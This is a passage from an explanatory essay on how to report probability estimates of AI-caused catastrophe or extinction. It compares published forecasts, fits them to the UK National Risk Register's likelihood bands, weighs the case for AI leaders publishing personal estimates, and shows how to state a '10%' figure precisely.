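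This approach avoids inventing a consensus and shows readers which claims rest on evidence, but it gives a finance ministry little to work with. "Some experts consider it implausible" could describe nine experts in ten or one in ten, and "implausible" could mean 3% or one in a million. A table showing the spread of the experts' estimates would keep the disagreement visible and give officials much more information.

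National risk registers express likelihood in broad numerical bands. The UK's 2023 National Risk Register has five: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. For accidents and natural hazards, the figure is the chance of a reasonable worst case within five years. The register treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that doesn't suit this kind of scoring, but the bands are easy to apply to the published forecasts. The second band would include the expert panel's 0.3% for a global catastrophe by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2100, which comes to about 0.7% over five years at a constant rate. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is at least 5.1% over five years, which puts it in the fourth band.

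Bands suit this subject because they avoid a false distinction between 0.3% and 0.5% and require everyone to use the same period. The register's impact scale works less well. Its highest level begins at about 1,000 deaths, so a very deadly flood and human extinction would get the same impact rating. Officials who read only the matrix could conclude that human extinction caused by AI deserves the same attention as any other severe but improbable emergency.

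### Whether to publish a personal estimate

Coxon accused senior people at AI companies of choosing sensible-sounding phrases for the press while expressing fear in private. If he is right, they have given the public a false picture without saying anything untrue. A number is harder to soften than a phrase, and others can hold the speaker to it. Investors, regulators and colleagues can ask someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction why they keep building the technology, and can notice if the figure changes when the company's interests do. Published figures will also be too low if people with alarming estimates keep quiet to avoid sounding extreme while people with low estimates speak freely.

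Accountability in the forecaster's sense, where predictions are scored against what happens, is much weaker. If humanity is still here in 2036, the likelihood ratio favouring someone who said 0.1% over Hubinger will be only about 1.1 to 1.

The first argument for withholding a number is that it can suggest more precision than the estimate has. Hinton's comment about wild guesses is rarely repeated as widely as his percentages. Numbers also act as anchors, pulling people's own estimates toward them. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A figure from the head of a research team can presumably influence people more than an obviously random number, and later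 surveys will partly measure how widely that figure has spread.

The remaining worry is that such warnings make people fatalistic, but the evidence for this is thin. LeCun argued in May 2026 that forecasts of mass unemployment from AI were making high-school students depressed (Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*), but forecasts of extinction might affect people differently. The Politico poll gives some reason to doubt that alarm turns into resignation. In it, 48% of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue, and people who had given up would have little reason to want a pause. Distrust may be the more serious problem, since 26% of respondents took such warnings for marketing.

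On balance, the case for publishing the estimate seems stronger, provided that it comes with a range and reasons. Withholding the number doesn't stop people from acting on it, and the usual substitute, a phrase like "significant chance", also anchors readers but can't be checked. Admitting uncertainty lowers trust less than many speakers fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range around a statistic, such as an unemployment figure, lowered people's trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal warnings of uncertainty lowered it more. Those were measured quantities, so the result may not fully apply to a guess about extinction.

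A company could ask all its researchers the same precisely worded question, anonymously, and publish the spread of answers. This would inform the public better than relying on whichever employee posts first, and it would also test Marks's claim that the most senior people are the most worried.

### Rewriting a bare "10%"

The sentence "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill us" could refer to at least five published estimates. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within a decade, and Ord's is for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. The AI models that Kauk questioned gave 10% for extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, as did the median AI researcher when asked about losing control. The expert panel gave 10% for a global catastrophe by 2100, assuming rapid progress.

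If the writer means the expert panel, "kill us" is wrong, because most of humanity could survive the event in question. The statement also leaves out the 2100 deadline and the assumption that AI matches the best humans by 2030, which doubles the figure. Headline writers cut whatever they can, so the essential parts should be in the same sentence as the number, where an editor is less likely to drop them by accident: "If AI matches the best humans by 2030, the median expert sees a 10% chance that it will kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100."

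A government needs more than a headline. It should know who made the estimate, how far other groups differ, what would change the figure, and what the figure can't be used for. A full version might read:

> In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. With no assumption about AI progress, the median estimate was 5% by 2100 and 0.3% by 2030. The estimate for 2100 was 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant then. These figures rest on judgment because there is no past catastrophe of this kind to measure from. Other forecasters' estimates for 2100, also with no assumption about progress, range from about 2% (superforecasters in 2022) to 12% (four AI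 models in September 2026). Faster progress than expected would be a reason to raise the 5%, and slower progress a reason to lower it. None of these figures shows how much a particular law or safety programme would reduce the risk.
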